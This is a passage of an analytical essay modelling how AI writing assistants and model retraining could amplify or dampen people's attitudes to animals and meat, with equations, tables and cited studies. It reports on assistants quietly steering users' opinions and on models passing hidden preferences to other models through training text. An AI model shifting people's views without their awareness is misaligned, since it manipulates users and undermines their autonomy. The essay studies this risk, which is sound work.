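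The examples use e = 0.05, q = 0.25 and k = 0.3. The social media experiment provides some support for k. The favourable assistant's full-sentence suggestions averaged about +0.80, and posts by people writing alone averaged −0.10. The assistant moved posts by 0.29, about a third of the gap between those averages. The value of q is close to the share of web pages with AI text, though most of those pages aren't co-written opinions. The value of e is a guess, because nobody knows how much of a shift in attitude lasts.

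Suppose people average +0.20 and the assistant's stance is +0.60, a gap of 0.40. People move 5% of the gap, to +0.22. The corpus averages 0.20 + (0.25 × 0.3 × 0.40) = +0.23, so with s = 1 the next model's stance is +0.23. That leaves a gap of 0.01, so the new model barely shifts people's opinions. Their average settles about 5% of the original gap closer to the first assistant's stance.

The table shows people's average attitude from the same start under different assumptions about the next model.

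| Next model | Start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the corpus average (s = 1) | +0.200 | +0.220 | +0.221 | +0.221 |
| Exaggerates it (s = 1.2) | +0.200 | +0.220 | +0.223 | +0.242 |
| Mutes it (s = 0.8) | +0.200 | +0.220 | +0.218 | +0.201 |
| Post-training holds it at +0.60 | +0.200 | +0.220 | +0.239 | +0.361 |

The four populations diverge only after the first generation. From then on, attitudes grow by about 1% a generation if s is 1.2 and shrink by about 1% if s is 0.8. At that growth rate, an attitude takes almost 70 generations to double.

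The largest change is in the last row, where the training text has no influence on the model's stance. If developers give every new model the same stance, people close about 40% of the gap in ten generations. They keep moving toward the model's stance because it stays fixed.

In these equations, growth begins once s exceeds 1, whatever the values of q and k, as long as people's opinions move at all. A model with s above 1 is always slightly more extreme than the people it learned from, so it keeps moving them further in the same direction. The amount of co-written text makes little difference, because people who have changed their minds put the new view into the corpus themselves. With s = 1.2, growth is 0.9% a generation if nobody publishes co-written text and 1.4% if people write everything with the assistant.

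If people's attitudes never move (e = 0) and s = 1.2, the model's stance settles at 22% stronger than people's. It would grow without limit only if s were above 13, because people keep adding text that expresses their original view.

### Other influences on people

The equations leave out everything else that affects what people think of animals, such as their families, the price of beef and a visit to a farm. Suppose these influences pull people back towards +0.20 as strongly as the assistant pulls them towards its own stance. The threshold for endless growth then rises from 1 to about 1.86. With s = 1.2, people's average rises to +0.26 and stays there. If post-training holds the assistant at +0.60, people's average settles at +0.40, halfway between +0.20 and +0.60.

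*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* presents a model that also gives people an anchor of this kind. Each person on a social network keeps some attachment to their original opinion and otherwise follows what their contacts post. An AI system rewrites the posts, pulling each one towards a fixed opinion. The paper compares the AI system to an "invisible neighbor" whom everyone hears and who never changes their mind.

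An AI writing assistant's influence can accumulate even if nobody retrains a model. Suppose everyone starts with the same opinion and gives it a weight of 20%, with the other 80% going to the posts they read, and the AI moves each post 10% of the way towards its own opinion. In the first round, people move 8% of the way to the AI's opinion. They then write posts from their new position, and the AI shifts those too, until people have moved 29% of the way. If they instead give their original opinion a weight of 50%, they move only 9% of the way in total. The result therefore depends heavily on how stubborn people are, and many are probably stubborn about meat.

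*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* argues that biases compound, so that each new model has stronger biases than the last. For that to happen, models must exaggerate biases enough to overcome whatever pulls people back.

### Why a model might exaggerate its training text

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) analyses what happens when developers train models on a growing mixture of human and model-made labels. It begins with the example of photographs of female healthcare workers, two-thirds nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. As in the faces experiment, always giving the more common answer, here "nurse", is the most accurate strategy, but the resulting labels lose the original proportions.

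If people use a model that always answers "nurse" to label new photographs, the next training set will have too many photographs labeled "nurse". On a scale from −1 (all doctors) to +1 (all nurses), the original photographs average +0.33 and the model's labels average +1, which is three times as high, so s is 3.

Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on this kind of drift. Suppose a model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than a certain error. However many rounds of training follow, the total drift can't exceed that error divided by the share of new examples that people made. With an error of 3 percentage points, the drift can reach at most 4 points if models make a quarter of the new examples, and at most 15 if they make 80%.

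The proof assumes that people's own examples keep the original proportions, as they would if e were 0. This may be reasonable for photographs of nurses, but it is less safe for opinions, because an assistant can change what people write even when they aren't using it. The limit also applies only to a fixed set of subjects, but an assistant might change how often people write about animals.

In one of their experiments, models labelled who appeared in photographs of activities such as cooking. In the activities the researchers tracked, 70% of the people in the original data were women, but the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95% when models made half of the new labels and 97% when they made 80%. Most of the increase came from the first model, before any feedback. In activities where men were the majority, the labels drifted towards men, so the same loop strengthened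 opposite stereotypes.

A language experiment gave a different result. Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to complete sentences from a collection in which 23% of the text was toxic. The model's completions were toxic less often, at 14.5%. This figure hadn't changed after 13 rounds of the loop when the model chose words at random according to their probabilities, but it fell to 11.5% when the model searched for the most likely completion. The same kind of loop can therefore strengthen one feature of a corpus and weaken another.

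Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, apply the argument about guessing to opinions. They asked GPT-4 to answer a survey question on immigration as 395 kinds of American. Its answers matched those of 55% of people. A model that answered in the same proportions as each group would have matched 45%, and one that always gave the group's most common answer would have matched 59%.

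That is closer to always choosing the majority view than to reproducing the spread of opinion. But pretraining rewards a model for giving each possible continuation its true probability, which would keep s near 1. Exaggeration is more likely to come from post-training, or from a product that shows only the most likely suggestion.

### What recent measurements show

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 survey questions about economics. The base models' answers were closer to people's. They showed differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, at about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. So post-training may turn a model that understates group differences into one that exaggerates them. However, these figures measure differences between groups,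 whereas s describes the overall average.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement of s in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed, and made 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models on each set by five routes, combining imitation of example answers with two methods that learn from comparisons or rewards.

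On questions that the training sets covered, all five routes produced models that leaned further towards the majority group than their training data did. If 60% of the answers come from one group, the corpus averages +0.20. A model that sides with that group 70% of the time averages +0.40, so s is 2. But s can't stay that high as the majority grows. When 90% of the answers come from one group, the corpus averages +0.80, and even a model that always sides with the group has an s of only 1.25. An attitude that grows this way therefore reaches a limit before everyone is at the end of the scale.

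The effect was smaller on questions that the training sets didn't cover, and it levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers. When the models reasoned before answering, they followed the proportions in the training data fairly closely. An assistant that completes sentences as the user types probably has less time to reason than one that drafts a whole article, so the two could have different values of s even if they use the same model. The study changed only the post-training data, but a forum post about meat would usually enter in pretraining.

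The result can even depend on how researchers ask. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared three models' own answers to the World Values Survey with the percentages they stated when asked how opinion is distributed. Entropy, which is higher when opinions are more mixed, was 0.77 for people, 0.17 to 0.51 for the models' own answers, and 0.83 to 0.87 for their stated percentages. A model can therefore describe a public as slightly more divided than it really is and still give nearly the same answer every time. The exaggerated uniformity of its own answers may matter more when someone asks it to argue about meat, while a request for an overview of the debate may produce the more even, muted picture.

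Models don't always exaggerate the majority's side either. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6-sol to choose between two positions on eight policy questions from Korean surveys. This table compares some of the public's answers with those the model gave when it wasn't told to play a particular person. The last column is the model's average divided by the public's, after converting both shares to the scale from −1 to +1.

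| Subject | Public choosing the first position | Model choosing it | Model's average divided by the public's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental priority | 68% | 100% | 2.8 |
| Work and family | 61% | 100% | 4.5 |
| Climate strategy | 70% | 1% | −2.5 |
| Economic support | 56% | 0% | −8.3 |

A negative number means the model gave the minority's answer. No single value of s fits these results. The test makes the answers look more extreme than ordinary writing would, because it offered no neutral option and used settings that make a model repeat its most likely answer. It also compared the model with the public rather than with its training text, most of which probably isn't Korean. But the results suggest that models have their own leanings on some questions.

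The debates in the same study support the same conclusion. Jang and colleagues had groups of six simulated citizens hold three rounds of discussion. On six of seven questions, the groups ended with similar opinions whether they had started all on one side, evenly split, or all on the other side. A loop that only amplified starting opinions would have moved the groups further apart.

A corrected second equation would add a constant, c, for the stance a model has when its corpus is evenly balanced. If s is 0.8 and c is +0.06, the stances of people and models slowly approach +0.30, whether they start above or below it, as in the earlier example of political lean.

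### Meat as the default

The best candidate for amplification is the assumption that dinner contains meat. When an assistant has no information about someone's tastes, it makes sense for it to suggest the most common kind of dish, just as it makes sense for the model in the nurse example to answer "nurse".

Suppose 80 in 100 recipes that people write contain meat. If each meat recipe scores −1 and every other recipe scores +1, the average is −0.60. A new model suggests meat in 90 in 100 recipes, for an average of −0.80, so s is 1.33. If people publish its recipes unchanged and these make up a quarter of all new ones, later models settle at 95 meat recipes in 100. The share of meat recipes in the whole corpus rises from 80% to about 84%, even though cooks' own tastes don't change.

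These numbers are invented, but the mechanism requires only a mild preference for the usual dish and a website that publishes what the model writes. Earlier research found that models picked the dish with meat more often than people's ratings justified, which is consistent with s above 1. It is less clear whether seeing more of these recipes changes what anyone thinks about animals.

The case that assistants amplify the majority's view is weaker for arguments. On at least one standard questionnaire, models express more concern for animals than the average American adult, so they don't seem to exaggerate that view when asked about animals directly. An assistant could therefore make both meat more common in recipes and concern for animals more common in essays.

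### Weaker views on both sides

The loop could dampen attitudes to animals if assistants make writing about them as noncommittal as some of the essays in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. The next model may then learn a weaker stance, as the hedging results from Brazilek and Dunn suggest. The muted toxicity in GPT-2 is another hint of dampening. An angry post about slaughterhouses isn't necessarily toxic, but a classifier or a model may treat it like toxic text.

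The average attitude may not show a loss of disagreement. If post-training holds the assistant's attitude at 0, an evenly divided population loses 40% of its disagreement in ten generations, while its average stays at 0.

Models seem to reach agreement more easily than people. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave groups of AI agents the starting answers of real people who had discussed a logic puzzle. Even after adjusting for people who never posted, the agents reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people did. Because the puzzle has a right answer, this is only weak evidence that models would also agree more easily about eating meat.

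There is also evidence against dampening. In the economics survey, the post-trained models doubled the differences between groups. A model asked to write as a cattle farmer or a vegan might therefore produce a caricature of either. Röttger and colleagues also found that AI paragraphs made writers' political opinions look more extreme.

### A lasting shift towards animal welfare

Displacement can only happen if the model has a stance of its own, and there is some evidence that models have one on animals. Both of Brazilek and Dunn's base models already favoured pro-welfare answers. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports a similar tilt in politics, with a base model taking the position of very liberal Democrats on 82% of the questions. Both tilts were present before post-training, so they must come from the pretraining text or from how the questions present the choice.

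If post-training preserves or adds to that stance, the assistant could keep pulling people towards moderate concern for animals. Liu, Xu and colleagues report results that suggest some methods would preserve it. When a model already favoured one group, further training on comparisons between answers left it close to its original preference, even if the new examples were evenly balanced. They also found that a model can pass its preferences to a smaller one through training text that contains no explicit questions about opinions. A developer who uses one model to train several others might therefore spread that model's stance on animals without using any text about animals.

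But a stance has to persist for many generations to close 40% of the gap, and so far developers haven't kept their models' stances steady. Gemini Flash became less critical of animal use over three versions, while Claude Opus went from last to first on ANIMA in one version. If successive models push opinion in different directions, much of the movement cancels out. People might also end up far from the assistant's position if habit returns them to their old views each evening.

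The loop could also shift attitudes in a direction that is bad for animals. The same calculation applies if a developer's post-training teaches every model that farming is a matter of personal choice.

### An experiment that could decide between them

Researchers could distinguish these cases by training copies of one model on different corpora, each with a known average opinion about meat. They would give every copy the same post-training, have it help people write, and then ask readers to judge the stance of its suggestions. Asking the models multiple-choice questions wouldn't be enough, since *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* found only a moderate correlation (r = 0.41) between the opinions models stated and the direction in which they pushed people's posts. For example, models expressed a favourable view of atheism, but their edits shifted posts against it.

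Here are invented results for each case, using three corpora.

| What the models do | Corpus at −0.40 | Corpus at 0 | Corpus at +0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerate | −0.60 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Mute | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Keep their own stance | +0.25 | +0.30 | +0.35 |

The slope from left to right gives s, which is 1.5 in the first row, 0.5 in the second and about 0.13 in the third. The middle column gives the stance a model adds by itself. In the third row, people would drift towards about +0.34 almost regardless of what they had written.

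The researchers would need to repeat the test with recipes, where the slope could be different, and record both the average and the spread of the suggestions. Asking the writers about their attitudes a few weeks later would give an estimate of e. Without that follow-up, the experiment could show which direction the text would shift, but not whether people's attitudes would shift with it.
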